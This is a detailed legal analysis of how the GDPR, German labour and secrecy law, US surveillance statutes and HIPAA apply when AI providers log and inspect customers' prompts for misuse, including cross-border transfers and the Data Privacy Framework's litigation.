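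In the final step, the provider has to consider what people reasonably expect. Someone who signs up for an AI service under clear terms can expect checks for fraud, but a patient who sends a medical report to an insurer may not know that an AI company will receive it. The EDPB gives weight to whether a company has a direct relationship with the person, and warns that a privacy notice alone does not make processing expected. The provider could reduce the impact on people by removing names before a comparison and restricting who can restore them. However, the EDPB counts a safeguard in the provider's favour only if the GDPR does not already require it.

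People can also object under Article 21. The provider must then stop using their data unless it shows compelling grounds that override their interests. It should be able to show these easily for a user it suspects of an attack, but a patient whose report remains in a complete log has a much stronger objection.

### Health data and suspected crimes

A provider that passes the legitimate-interests test still needs a separate exception under Article 9 to process data on health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and some other matters, which the article otherwise prohibits.

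A hospital acting as controller can use Article 9's exception for healthcare, which also covers a provider that processes prompts on the hospital's instructions. If the provider searches the same prompts for its own safety purposes, it becomes a controller for that search and needs a separate exception. Patients have not given the provider explicit consent. The exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law, and the exception for legal claims does not obviously extend to a log kept in case something goes wrong.

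In Meta v Bundeskartellamt (2023), the Court of Justice held that when a company collects a set of data as a whole and cannot separate out the sensitive items, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9. It also held that the article's prohibition applies whether or not the company was looking for sensitive information. A complete log of a hospital's or insurer's prompts would almost certainly contain sensitive information.

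Providers could respond that they encounter health data only incidentally, and two rulings offer some support. In a 2019 case on search engines, GC and Others, the Court accepted that Article 9 applied to operators only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice meant after someone asked them to remove a result. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne used similar reasoning in 2025 when it refused to stop Meta training AI on public posts. The comparison is weak for medical prompts, however, because they are private and the provider can expect to receive them from a hospital.

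It is unclear whether the Digital Omnibus would solve this. White reports that the Council's position would allow more use of sensitive data for biometric verification and AI training, but does not mention a similar change for misuse monitoring. Writing an exception for misuse monitoring into law, with limits on what providers may keep, would be more reliable than interpreting the existing exceptions broadly.

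Article 10 allows a company to process data on criminal offences only under official control or where EU or national law authorises the processing and provides safeguards. GC and Others established that this rule covers reports of criminal proceedings even if the person is never convicted. Whether it covers a classifier's label such as "probable fraud" is less certain. A low-confidence score attached to one request seems too tentative to be covered, but an investigator's file that names a person and describes a suspected offence seems much more likely to be. Whether the processing is allowed may also vary between countries, since national law can authorise it.

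### Accuracy, minimisation and deletion

Article 5 applies whichever legal basis a provider uses. Its data minimisation principle limits collection to what the purpose requires. A provider that uses prompts to find account takeovers might need login times and network addresses, but not the full text of every attached file. The purpose limitation principle prevents the provider from later using the same data to train a model or assess a customer's commercial potential without a new justification.

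The GDPR sets no maximum storage period. Article 5(1)(e) allows a company to keep identifiable data only for as long as the purpose requires, so neither 30 days nor 90 is automatically lawful. Separate deadlines for different kinds of data are easier to defend than a single one. A provider might delete ordinary prompts within days, keep flagged ones for a month, and keep the evidence in a confirmed case until the customer's appeal is over.

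Accuracy is a greater problem for misuse monitoring than for many other security checks. At the false-alarm rates described earlier, a log of a large provider's traffic would contain thousands of false accusations. Article 5(1)(d) requires reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate personal data, so the provider should record an alert as a suspicion and remove it after a reviewer clears the user. It should also send the correction to anyone who received the original alert, as Article 19 generally requires.

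### Automatic bans and impact assessments

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a company makes solely by automated means, if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. A chatbot's refusal to answer one prompt will rarely qualify. Closing a freelancer's account might, if the freelancer depends on it for work. Article 22 protects individuals, so it does not cover a ban on a large company's account, though an employee who loses a job over an alert could invoke it.

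The GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions can apply even when a person makes the final decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision when lenders relied heavily on it. The same could be true of a misuse score that an inspection service sends to an employer, if the employer relies heavily on it. Also in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers as automated because human involvement was little more than symbolic. A reviewer therefore needs the authority and time to reach a different conclusion from the automated system's.

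Article 22 permits fully automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. For contract and consent, the company must let the person contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. These rights conflict with privacy settings that prevent staff from reading prompts. If the provider has neither a stored prompt nor a human reviewer, it has little basis for reconsidering a ban. A practical compromise is to have the customer review the evidence, or to suspend the account temporarily until the user agrees to share it.

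In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission also proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi found that the Council's first draft had removed them, along with the narrower definition of personal data.

Large monitoring systems will usually need a data protection impact assessment under Article 35, a written study of the risks and how the controller plans to reduce them. Guidelines endorsed by the EDPB list nine criteria, and processing that meets two of them will normally require an assessment. Cross-customer monitoring could easily meet five: it scores people, watches them systematically, operates at large scale, combines data from different sources and may include sensitive information. A single-request filter is less risky but may still need an assessment in a hospital. If the assessment shows a high risk that the controller cannot reduce, the controller must consult the regulator before starting,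 under Article 36.

### A German employer and an inspection service

Suppose the Frankfurt insurer sends all its employees' prompts to an inspection service in Munich. The service checks for stolen credentials and attempts to extract customer data, then sends alerts to the insurer's security team. The service receives a code for each employee instead of a name, and the insurer keeps the key that links codes to names.

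The insurer is the controller because it decided to monitor its staff for these purposes. The service is its processor and needs an Article 28 contract. Under the EDPB's draft, the coded prompts are also personal data for the service, since the insurer can identify its employees. If the service also compares the prompts with those of its other clients to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that work. The insurer could prevent this by prohibiting that reuse in the contract.

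Consent is a poor basis because employees depend on their employer and may not feel free to refuse. Section 26 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act has long provided a special basis for processing employee data, but the Court of Justice cast doubt on it in 2023 when examining an almost identical rule from the state of Hesse. The insurer would be safer relying on legitimate interests, with a written explanation of the threat and why milder measures would not work. Processing the medical reports in the prompts also requires an Article 9 exception, and insurers may have secrecy duties beyond the GDPR.

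German labour courts restrict how closely an employer can watch its staff. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court rejected evidence from software that had secretly recorded everything an employee typed, because the employer had no concrete suspicion beforehand. The insurer's system is less intrusive, because it examines only prompts to one work tool and employees know about it. But prompts can show how often someone needs help, how quickly they work and what they do not understand. A complete record that managers could search would come much closer to the keylogging case than a filter that reports only serious alerts would.

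The works council, which represents the employees, also has to agree. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act requires this whenever an employer introduces technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Labour courts have long read this to include any technology capable of such monitoring, even if the employer does not plan to use it that way. An inspection service that links alerts to individual employees is therefore covered. If the employer and the works council cannot agree, a conciliation board decides.

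A 2024 decision of the Hamburg Labour Court shows a limit of this right. An employer had allowed staff to use ChatGPT through their private accounts, and the works council tried to stop it. The court refused, partly because the employer had no access to the records and so could not use them to monitor anyone. On this reasoning, monitoring by the model's provider might not require the works council's agreement if the results stay with the provider, but would if the provider sent the employer alerts about individual employees.

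A works council's agreement does not make unlawful monitoring lawful. In December 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in a German case about personnel software, that agreements between employers and works councils must comply with the GDPR's general rules and that courts can review them fully. A useful agreement would list the threats covered, prohibit using alerts to judge performance, set deletion dates, and require both the security team and the data protection officer to approve before anyone uses the key to identify an employee. The works council could be present when that happens.

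Two further changes could affect the insurer. The AI Act classifies some systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk, which brings extra duties. The inspection service might fall into that category if it ranks employees by risk, but may not if it looks only for security threats. Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers have postponed those duties until at least December 2027. Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026), for the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concluded that the Commission's original Omnibus proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. For now, the insurer's employees can use Article 15 of the GDPR to request a copy of the alerts about them.

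## When inspection counts as sending data abroad

The Munich service never sent a prompt outside the EU. If the Frankfurt insurer had chosen an American service, it would also have had to satisfy Chapter V of the GDPR (Articles 44 to 50), which restricts transfers of personal data to "third countries" (those outside the European Economic Area). Even if a provider may lawfully read a prompt in Munich, it needs a separate legal ground to let someone read it in Seattle.

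### Who receives the data, and where

The GDPR does not define a transfer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) set three conditions, all of which must hold. First, the exporter must be a controller or processor subject to the GDPR for the processing in question. Second, it must send personal data, or otherwise make it available, to another controller or processor, the importer. Third, the importer must be in a third country, whether or not the GDPR also applies to it directly.

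The test applies however briefly the importer has the data. The EDPB counts remote access as a transfer even when the data only appear on a screen. Sending a prompt to a US inspection service would therefore be a transfer even if the service held it in memory for half a second and stored nothing. Encrypted data that only cross a foreign cable on the way to another European server are harder to fit into the definition, because the exporter has not made them available to anyone abroad.

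An exporter can also make data available without sending it. The EDPB's examples include creating an account and granting access rights to an existing one. On that reading, a US engineer's permission to open a log in Frankfurt could count as a transfer before the engineer uses it. A provider that wants to avoid that risk has to withdraw the permission, because telling the engineer not to use it may not be enough.

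The EDPB does not count it as a transfer when an exporter's own employee opens its data abroad, because the employee is part of the company and no second party receives the data. In one of its examples, an employee of a Polish company travels to a third country and opens the company's database on his laptop. An analyst from the Frankfurt insurer could likewise read flagged prompts during a trip to New York without making a transfer.

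A US provider's own staff are not treated the same way when the insurer is the exporter. If the insurer buys directly from a US company with no European office, that company is a separate party in a third country, and the EDPB treats its remote access as a transfer from its European customers. If the insurer buys from the provider's Irish subsidiary and the US parent's staff read the logs, the subsidiary may be exporting data to its parent, because companies in the same group can be separate controllers or processors.

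Ordinary processing, like human review, can count as a transfer abroad. If the insurer switches on AWS's global routing and a prompt goes to Sydney, whether the data has been transferred to Australia depends on who runs the machines there. It has if a separate company runs them, even another Amazon company. The EU has made no general finding that Australia's privacy law is adequate. When there is a transfer, the processor that passes the data on is also an exporter, and the insurer remains responsible for its choice of processor.

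People who send their own data directly to a foreign company are not exporters. The EDPB gives the example of Maria in Rome, who types her address into a foreign clothing shop's website. The GDPR applies to the shop because it targets European customers, but Chapter V does not apply until the shop passes her address to another company outside Europe. A claims handler at the insurer differs from Maria because the handler acts for a company and sends somebody else's medical report.

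Even without a transfer, the company has to consider the risks of processing data abroad, including excessive government access. The EDPB suggests that a company might reasonably forbid staff to take laptops to certain countries. A company does not need a transfer contract when its own employee works abroad, but the National Law Review recommends a written policy for answering police requests.

### The permitted routes

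The simplest route is an adequacy decision under Article 45, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Exporters can then send data there without further authorisation. The decision for the United States covers only companies that certify each year that they follow the rules of the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. An insurer therefore has to check that the US company receiving its prompts is on the framework's list and that the company's certification covers the data.

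Without an adequacy decision, exporters usually rely on Article 46, which allows transfers with appropriate safeguards. The most common safeguard is a set of standard contractual clauses, whose text the Commission has approved. The clauses come in different versions, and the parties must know whether the inspection service is a controller or a processor to choose the right one. The clauses require the importer to tell the exporter about government requests where the law allows, to challenge requests that appear unlawful, and to disclose no more than necessary.

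The Commission wrote these clauses for importers not already subject to the GDPR, which leaves a gap because a US provider that decides to monitor European users may fall under the GDPR directly. The EDPB noted in 2023 that the Commission was developing another set of clauses for that situation. Large corporate groups can instead use binding corporate rules, approved by regulators, for transfers between their own companies.

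Because a contract cannot bind a foreign intelligence agency, the exporter must carry out a transfer assessment, starting with a map of where the data go and which legal mechanism each transfer relies on. The National Law Review explains that the map must include remote access, and that an exporter relying on an adequacy decision needs to do no more while the decision remains in force. An exporter relying on contractual clauses must also examine whether the importer's national law or practice undermines them. If it does, the exporter must add safeguards or stop the transfer.

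Encryption is poorly suited to misuse monitoring because it keeps data from a foreign government only if the importer cannot decrypt the data either, and an inspection service has to read the prompt. JD Supra's *EDPB adopts measures on post Schrems II* reported that the EDPB's 2020 draft recommendations found no adequate safeguard for cloud companies that needed readable data. The draft reached the same conclusion about remote access for business purposes by another company in the same group.

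The final text of the EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020* (2021) is more permissive. It lets an exporter proceed without extra safeguards if it can demonstrate and document that it has no reason to believe the problematic law will apply in practice to its data and importer. This is difficult to show when the importer is a large AI company that handles communications for millions of foreigners, but it might be easier when the importer is a small inspection firm that receives only code from a manufacturer.

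Article 49 provides exceptions for situations such as explicit consent, important public interests and legal claims, but none suits routine monitoring. The insurer cannot realistically obtain consent from every claimant, and the public interest must be one that EU or national law recognises. A last exception, for a company's compelling legitimate interests, covers only non-repetitive transfers that concern a limited number of people, and the company must notify the regulator. A provider might use Article 49 to send evidence of one planned attack to specialists in the United States, but not to send them every prompt in case one reveals an attack.

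### From Schrems II to the Latombe appeal

The Court of Justice has twice annulled the adequacy decision that transfers to the United States relied on. It struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, the Privacy Shield, in 2020 (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). Both cases began with complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, and lawyers call the rulings Schrems I and Schrems II.

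In Schrems II, the Court found that US surveillance law allowed more access than was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective judicial remedy. It upheld standard contractual clauses but required exporters to suspend transfers when the clauses could not secure essentially equivalent protection. The judgment took effect without a grace period.

The United States responded with a 2022 executive order that limited signals intelligence to what was necessary and proportionate. The order also led to the Data Protection Review Court, a body within the executive branch that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Because of these changes, the Commission adopted the Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. The surveillance limits protect data however it is transferred, so companies relying on contractual clauses can also cite them in their assessments.

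Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the review court was not independent and that US agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, the General Court held that bulk collection requires judicial review afterwards, which the review court provides, but not prior authorisation. Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic data transfers where the DPF stands post Latombe* (2025) notes that the judgment left the adequacy decision fully in force.

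Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, asking it to set aside the judgment and annul the framework (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). The Court had not ruled by 19 November 2026, when Duball (2026) reported on the case in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. More than 3,700 organisations were then taking part in the framework.

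On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held in Trump v. Slaughter that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. This is a problem for the framework because the FTC enforces the promises companies make under it, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, counts 259 references to the FTC in the adequacy decision and calls on the European Commission to withdraw the decision. noyb also argues that the review court's independence rests only on an executive order, which the president can change.

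European regulators were more cautious. Writing as chair of the EDPB, Talus (2026) asked the Commission in the letter *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* to assess whether the ruling affects the framework. Talus notes that the adequacy decision expressly relied on the limits on dismissing FTC commissioners, which the Court has now removed.

EU and US officials dispute that this is fatal to the framework. As Duball reports, Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, said the FTC could still enforce companies' promises and that most complaints would be settled before reaching it. Propp and Swire, in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, reject the further claim that the ruling undoes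 the procedure for surveillance complaints.

These replies answer only part of noyb's objection. An agency can keep all its powers and still lose its independence, which EU law also requires. The distinction between commercial oversight and surveillance complaints is more persuasive, because the two depend on different bodies. But the review court is also part of the executive branch. Months before the ruling, Nash (2025) had called the framework vulnerable to shifts in Washington in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*.

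The pending appeal may not settle this. Appeals to the Court of Justice concern points of law, and EU courts normally judge a decision by the circumstances at the time of its adoption, in this case 2023. Schrems told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in August 2026 that his legal team was drafting a separate challenge, but he had not filed it by mid-November. A European company can lawfully rely on the framework for now, but it would be imprudent to build a monitoring system that could not operate without it.

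### Orders from US courts and agencies

The transfer rules in Chapter V of the GDPR start from an exporter's decision to make data available. A government may instead order the provider to hand data over, and US law can require this even for records the provider has never brought to the United States.

The main statute for criminal investigations is the CLOUD Act of 2018. Congress passed it after Microsoft refused to surrender emails stored in Dublin, arguing that a US warrant did not reach Ireland. The Act requires providers of communications and remote computing services to disclose records in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store them. Investigators still need the appropriate order, which for the content of communications is usually a warrant from a judge based on probable cause. If a US cloud host can retrieve a flagged prompt from its server in Frankfurt, a US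 court can probably order it to do so.

Intelligence agencies use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which was central to Schrems II. A special court approved general procedures for up to a year at a time, and the agencies then directed providers to help them collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. The agencies did not need a separate order for each target, and targets did not have to be criminal suspects.

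Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. Existing orders and directives to providers remain in effect until they expire, and the court can still punish a provider that disobeys (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the end date as 17 March 2027. As of 20 November, senior Democrats were trying to renew the law before the new Congress, while opponents wanted major reforms first.

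If Congress does not renew section 702, agencies will generally need an individual order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would remove a large part of the European objection to US law. Exporters cannot yet count on this change, because Congress may renew the section, and two Senate committee chairs have asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. A transfer assessment written in late 2026 should therefore treat section 702 as operative and schedule a review for March.

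Under GDPR Article 48, a foreign court or agency's order to transfer data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Under such a treaty, US investigators ask the authorities of a European country to obtain the evidence. Article 48 still allows transfers on other lawful grounds, but the EDPB's guidance requires a company that responds directly to a foreign order to have both a legal basis under Article 6 and a ground for transfer under Chapter V, and the order alone provides neither.

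A provider served with a US warrant for European prompts can therefore face penalties in Europe for disclosing them and in the United States for refusing. It can ask the US court to narrow or cancel the warrant because of the conflict, but the court need not agree. The CLOUD Act creates a procedure for such objections only where the other government has an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have agreements. The EU opened talks in 2019 but had not concluded one by the end of 2025.

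Private litigation can have similar effects. The *New York Times* is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and on 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. The order applied to consumer ChatGPT accounts and to businesses using OpenAI's standard developer service. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its privacy commitments, but a district judge upheld it in June. The general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025.

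For more than four months, the preservation order overrode the 30-day deletion period for OpenAI's business customers. The order only required OpenAI to keep data, but in a later dispute in the same case, the court made it give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The preservation order did not affect ZDR customers because OpenAI had no records of theirs to preserve. A provider that starts logging prompts to monitor misuse creates records that a litigant can ask a court to preserve beyond any promised deletion date.

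### Why European storage leaves a US company exposed

Whether a US order reaches data depends on who controls the data. If a US parent company can instruct its Irish subsidiary to retrieve a file, or its own engineers can retrieve it, a US court can order the company to produce it even if the file is stored in Frankfurt. Section 702 likewise has no exemption for data that a provider keeps on European machines. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French public data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. He added that this had never happened.

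The GDPR does not forbid companies to use an EU subsidiary of a foreign group as a processor. The EDPB gives the example of a Danish company that hires such a subsidiary. The subsidiary handles the data only in the EU, and nobody outside the EU, including the parent company, has access. This is not a transfer, even though foreign law may allow authorities to demand the data. A transfer would occur if the subsidiary complied with such a demand. If it did so against the Danish company's instructions, it would also become an independent controller for that disclosure and be responsible for it under the GDPR.

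Before signing, the Danish company still has to vet the provider, because Article 28 allows it to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. The EDPB warns that foreign laws may put a processor's reliability in doubt, so the company could ask whether the parent has any technical means of opening the records and who would resist a demand for them. A customer that only stores files can encrypt them and keep the key, so the provider has nothing readable to surrender. If the provider has to inspect the files for misuse, that protection is lost during the inspection, and for longer if the provider keeps a readable log.

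Choosing a European provider without a US parent considerably reduces the exposure but may not remove it. US courts can claim jurisdiction over foreign companies that do enough business in the United States, and European governments have their own powers to demand data.

### Four arrangements tested

Suppose the Frankfurt insurer and its provider already have a legal basis for monitoring and an exception for the health data. Chapter V does not bar any of the following four arrangements outright in late 2026, although two depend heavily on the framework.

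| Arrangement | Is there a transfer? | Position in late 2026 | If the Court annuls the framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A US company inspects prompts on a server in the US | Yes, even if it stores nothing | Conditional | Doubtful, because the company must read the prompts |
| Prompts stay on a European server and staff of a US company read some of them | Yes | Conditional | Doubtful for every prompt they can open |
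| Only reviewers at a European company can read the prompts | No | Open, but exposed to US orders if the parent is American | No change |
| Europe sends a safety signal without content | No if the signal is anonymous, usually yes if it carries a user code | Open if anonymous, otherwise conditional | Workable if the key to the code stays in Europe |

**A US inspection server** is the easiest arrangement to analyse. The insurer sends medical reports to a separate company in a third country, so it needs a legal route for transferring all of them, including the great majority that contain no sign of misuse. If that company has joined the framework, the insurer can rely on the framework today. Otherwise the arrangement is unlawful unless the insurer has contractual clauses and an assessment that explains why US surveillance law will not in practice affect readable medical reports.

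If staff in the United States read data remotely from a server in Europe, the data still counts as sent abroad. Keeping the server in Europe can greatly reduce the amount of data that reaches the United States, particularly if the system releases one flagged prompt at a time and records who opened it. This helps the provider show that it takes no more than it needs. The benefit is small if a US team has permission to search the entire log, even if it rarely does so.

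Using European reviewers avoids a transfer only if they work for a company in the EEA and nobody at the US parent can access the data, including the engineers who maintain the system. A reviewer who pastes a suspicious prompt into a message to headquarters has made a transfer. Companies have begun to offer regional review of this kind. The parent is still subject to US orders, but the provider does not need the framework for its day-to-day operations.

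Under this arrangement, detection can still cover traffic from outside Europe. Chapter V restricts exports of personal data from the EU but not imports, so a provider could bring records from Singapore and the United States to a monitoring centre in Dublin and compare them with European ones. Laws in the other countries might stop the records from leaving. The EDPB also considers it a transfer when an EU processor returns personal data to a foreign controller, even if the data came from that controller and concern nobody in Europe. A provider that moved its analysis to Dublin would therefore need a transfer route to send detailed findings back to its home country.

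**A safety signal** is the most promising kind of data to compare across borders. Chapter V does not apply if the signal is anonymous, such as a bare count of a large customer's alerts. But linking activity across regions requires a consistent user code, which usually makes the signal personal data. The provider then needs one of the same legal routes as for a full prompt.

A provider that sends abroad only alert counts, with codes in place of users' names, would find the transfer easier to justify under contractual clauses. The EDPB accepts coding as an effective extra safeguard when only the exporter holds the information needed to identify people and foreign authorities cannot work out identities from other records. An inspector can use a count of alerts without knowing the user's name, but cannot use a prompt without reading it. A code computed from an email address by a public formula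 would fail, because an agency could run the same formula on a list of addresses and look for matches. A random code, with the key kept in Europe, would be much safer, although the US parent must not hold billing records under the same code.

Signals postpone some transfers instead of eliminating them. When the US team receives a severe alert, it may need to see the prompt to decide whether the threat is real. Sending that prompt requires a transfer route, but the provider can explain why it needs this particular record. Alternatively, the provider can ask a reviewer in Europe to read the prompt and send back only a conclusion.

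## Professional and sectoral secrecy rules

Even if the Frankfurt insurer meets every GDPR condition for sending prompts to an American provider that has joined the Data Privacy Framework, its claims handlers could still face prosecution. If the insurer sells private health, accident or life cover, section 203 of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime for its staff to disclose policyholders' secrets without authority. The maximum penalty is normally a year in prison.

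Secrecy rules apply to disclosures both at home and abroad, so an adequacy decision for the United States does not release a doctor or lawyer from a duty of confidentiality. They also protect material that the GDPR does not cover, such as merger plans that contain no personal data.

### Section 203 and outside helpers

Section 203 also covers many professions outside insurance. Ortsamt Blumenthal's *Auszug aus dem Strafgesetzbuch*, a Bremen district office's extract from the criminal code, lists doctors, pharmacists, psychologists, lawyers, notaries, auditors and tax advisers.

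Until 2017, professionals in Germany bound by secrecy rules took a legal risk whenever they let an outside computer contractor see confidential files without the client's consent. The German government's bill to fix this, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuregelung des Schutzes von Geheimnissen* (2017), rejects asking everyone affected for consent as unworkable. Parliament passed the reform later that year.

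Professionals may now disclose secrets to outsiders who help with their work, but only as far as is needed to use that help. They must make sure the helper has promised secrecy. If a professional neglects this and the helper leaks a secret, the professional commits an offence. A helper who leaks also faces up to a year in prison, and the same rules apply to a helper's subcontractors.

A company that runs a model to summarise medical reports fits this description of a helper, but its misuse monitoring fits less clearly. The provider can argue that the disclosure is necessary because the customer cannot get the model without the monitoring. A prosecutor could reply that searching for weapons research does not help a doctor treat patients, and that the doctor could have chosen a model with less intrusive checks. The wording of section 203 does not settle this. As under the GDPR, the provider's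 argument seems stronger when monitoring is used to spot stolen credentials than when it is used to compare customers.

Section 203 punishes disclosure to another person, which favors automated inspection. A filter that checks a prompt in memory and deletes it, on a machine whose contents no employee can open, arguably discloses nothing. A stored log is harder to defend. The German federal government describes making secrets accessible to an outside helper as disclosure in itself, so permission to open the log may count as disclosure even if nobody uses it.

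### Health records under HIPAA

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds health plans and most hospitals and doctors. An outside company that handles identifiable patient records ("protected health information") for them is a "business associate". A hospital must have a business associate agreement (BAA) with the company before sending it any records, but does not need patients' consent.

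HIPAA requires this contract even if no human at the company will read the records. The US health department applies the rule even to cloud companies that store encrypted records without holding the key. An inspection service that must decrypt prompts in order to check them has a much weaker claim to be exempt. HIPAA does not require hospitals to keep records in the United States, although some state Medicaid contracts do.

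A BAA can let the company use records for its services to the hospital, for its own "proper management and administration", and to meet its legal responsibilities. The regulations do not define management and administration. Checking whether someone has stolen a hospital's credentials probably qualifies. Searching the prompts of many hospitals for a criminal campaign against third parties is harder to justify on that basis. HIPAA also allows combining several customers' records, called data aggregation, but only to analyze those customers' own health care operations.

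OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* (2024), which contains the company's BAA, is broader. It lets OpenAI use patient records in connection with "exercising its rights under the Agreement", which would include any right to monitor that the main contract grants. HIPAA also requires companies to limit most uses of records to the minimum necessary. A hospital that signs the addendum agrees that everything it sends already meets that standard, so the hospital is responsible for trimming its prompts. A regulator could still ask whether OpenAI needed to keep everything it received.

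The addendum allowed businesses building on OpenAI's models to send patient records only through a zero-retention service. Anthropic similarly offered a business associate agreement (BAA) only to customers who qualified for zero retention. HIPAA never required zero retention, but many buyers could reasonably have concluded from these policies that it did. Both companies have since changed their terms.

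OpenAI now accepts patient records in two settings that retain data, if the customer has signed the addendum. In Private Retention, OpenAI keeps prompts in encrypted logs that its staff may not read unless the law requires it. In Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep prompts that its classifiers flag, and staff may read them. OpenAI can impose either setting on a zero-data-retention customer for particular models after giving written notice. It reserves Safety Retention for when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

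Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* describes a "HIPAA-ready" service that keeps prompts for 30 days and can use Claude Fable 5. A hospital can instead buy zero retention under the same BAA, but then it normally cannot use Fable. It cannot combine the two options in one developer account. Anthropic's pages conflict on whether the BAA covers models bought through a cloud host. *Covered Models* excludes them, while a general Anthropic page on the BAA includes Claude in Microsoft Foundry. A hospital buying through a cloud host should get written confirmation of whether the BAA applies.

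A safety signal could avoid most of these limits. HIPAA stops applying to data once a company removes 18 kinds of identifiers and has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a patient, or once an expert finds the risk of identification very small. The BAA must allow the company to de-identify the data.

### A discharge letter flagged by mistake

A hospital might use a model to draft a discharge letter for a farmer recovering from poisoning by a pesticide chemically related to nerve agents. The letter names the substance, estimates the dose and describes the antidote, so a classifier could label it as possible chemical weapons work. A doctor would quickly see the mistake if secrecy rules allowed them to read the letter.

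| Who wants to open the letter | Under HIPAA | Under section 203 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The treating doctor | Yes | Yes, because sharing with the hospital's own clinical staff is not disclosure |
| A security analyst employed by the hospital | Yes, as far as the job requires | Yes, if the hospital has made this part of the analyst's work |
| The provider's automated check | Yes, with a BAA | Probably, if nobody at the provider can open the text |
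| A human reviewer at the provider | Only if the BAA and the service setting allow it | Doubtful if the review serves the provider's own purposes |
| A toxicologist hired by the provider | Only under a subcontract with the same restrictions | Only if the hospital needs that help, and under a promise of secrecy |

In an American hospital, whether the provider's reviewer may read the letter depends mainly on the service setting. With zero retention, no letter is stored. With OpenAI's Safety Retention, a reviewer may read the letter and clear the hospital. With Private Retention, nobody at OpenAI may read it unless the law requires it, so another automated check or the hospital has to correct the mistake. If an employee opened it anyway, OpenAI would have to report this to the hospital promptly.

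A German hospital could bind the provider's reviewers to secrecy by contract and still breach section 203 if it did not need their help. The patient could release the hospital from its duty of secrecy, but someone recovering from poisoning is badly placed to judge a clause about AI monitoring. Showing the letter to a reviewer in Seattle would also be a transfer under the GDPR. It is much safer to send the alert to the hospital and have one of its own doctors open the letter.

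Emergency exceptions to secrecy rules do not cover false alarms. HIPAA lets a hospital disclose records to someone who can prevent a serious and imminent threat, and section 34 of the German Criminal Code can justify a disclosure that averts a present danger. Both require a reason to believe the danger exists, and a classifier's label on a medical letter does not provide one.

### Lawyers and the Heppner ruling

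American lawyers must keep confidential almost everything they learn while representing a client. Courts separately recognise attorney-client privilege, which lets a client refuse to reveal confidential communications with a lawyer, and work product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation. A prompt can be confidential without being privileged. Letting an AI company read a lawyer's prompt could breach the lawyer's duty of confidentiality, destroy the client's privilege, or do neither.

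The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies the duty of confidentiality to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers should read a tool's terms, or consult someone who has, to find out who can access what they enter. They need the client's informed consent before entering client information into a tool that learns from its inputs, and a standard clause in an engagement letter is not enough. This consent rule does not cover a tool whose provider stores prompts for misuse checks but never trains on them, though the lawyer still has to judge the risk of disclosure. The opinion is only guidance, since the states set the binding rules.

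The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, warns in its guide that misuse logs may contain client material, that human moderators may read them, and that providers often keep them for 30 days even when the model itself retains nothing. The ARDC does not ban systems that keep these logs, but it recommends systems with the logs switched off as "generally more appropriate" for sensitive information.

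German lawyers face firmer limits under section 43e of the federal law on lawyers, which the 2017 reform added. It requires a written contract that restricts the service company to the secrets it needs. If a lawyer buys a service for one particular case, the client must consent. For services performed abroad, the German government proposed requiring the foreign country to protect the secrets about as well as Germany does. Parliament added an exception for secrets that do not need such protection.

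This foreign protection test is separate from the GDPR's. The Data Privacy Framework concerns personal data and does not establish whether an American court would respect a German client's confidences. A lawyer in Frankfurt could therefore comply with Chapter V when sending prompts to a certified US company and still break section 43e.

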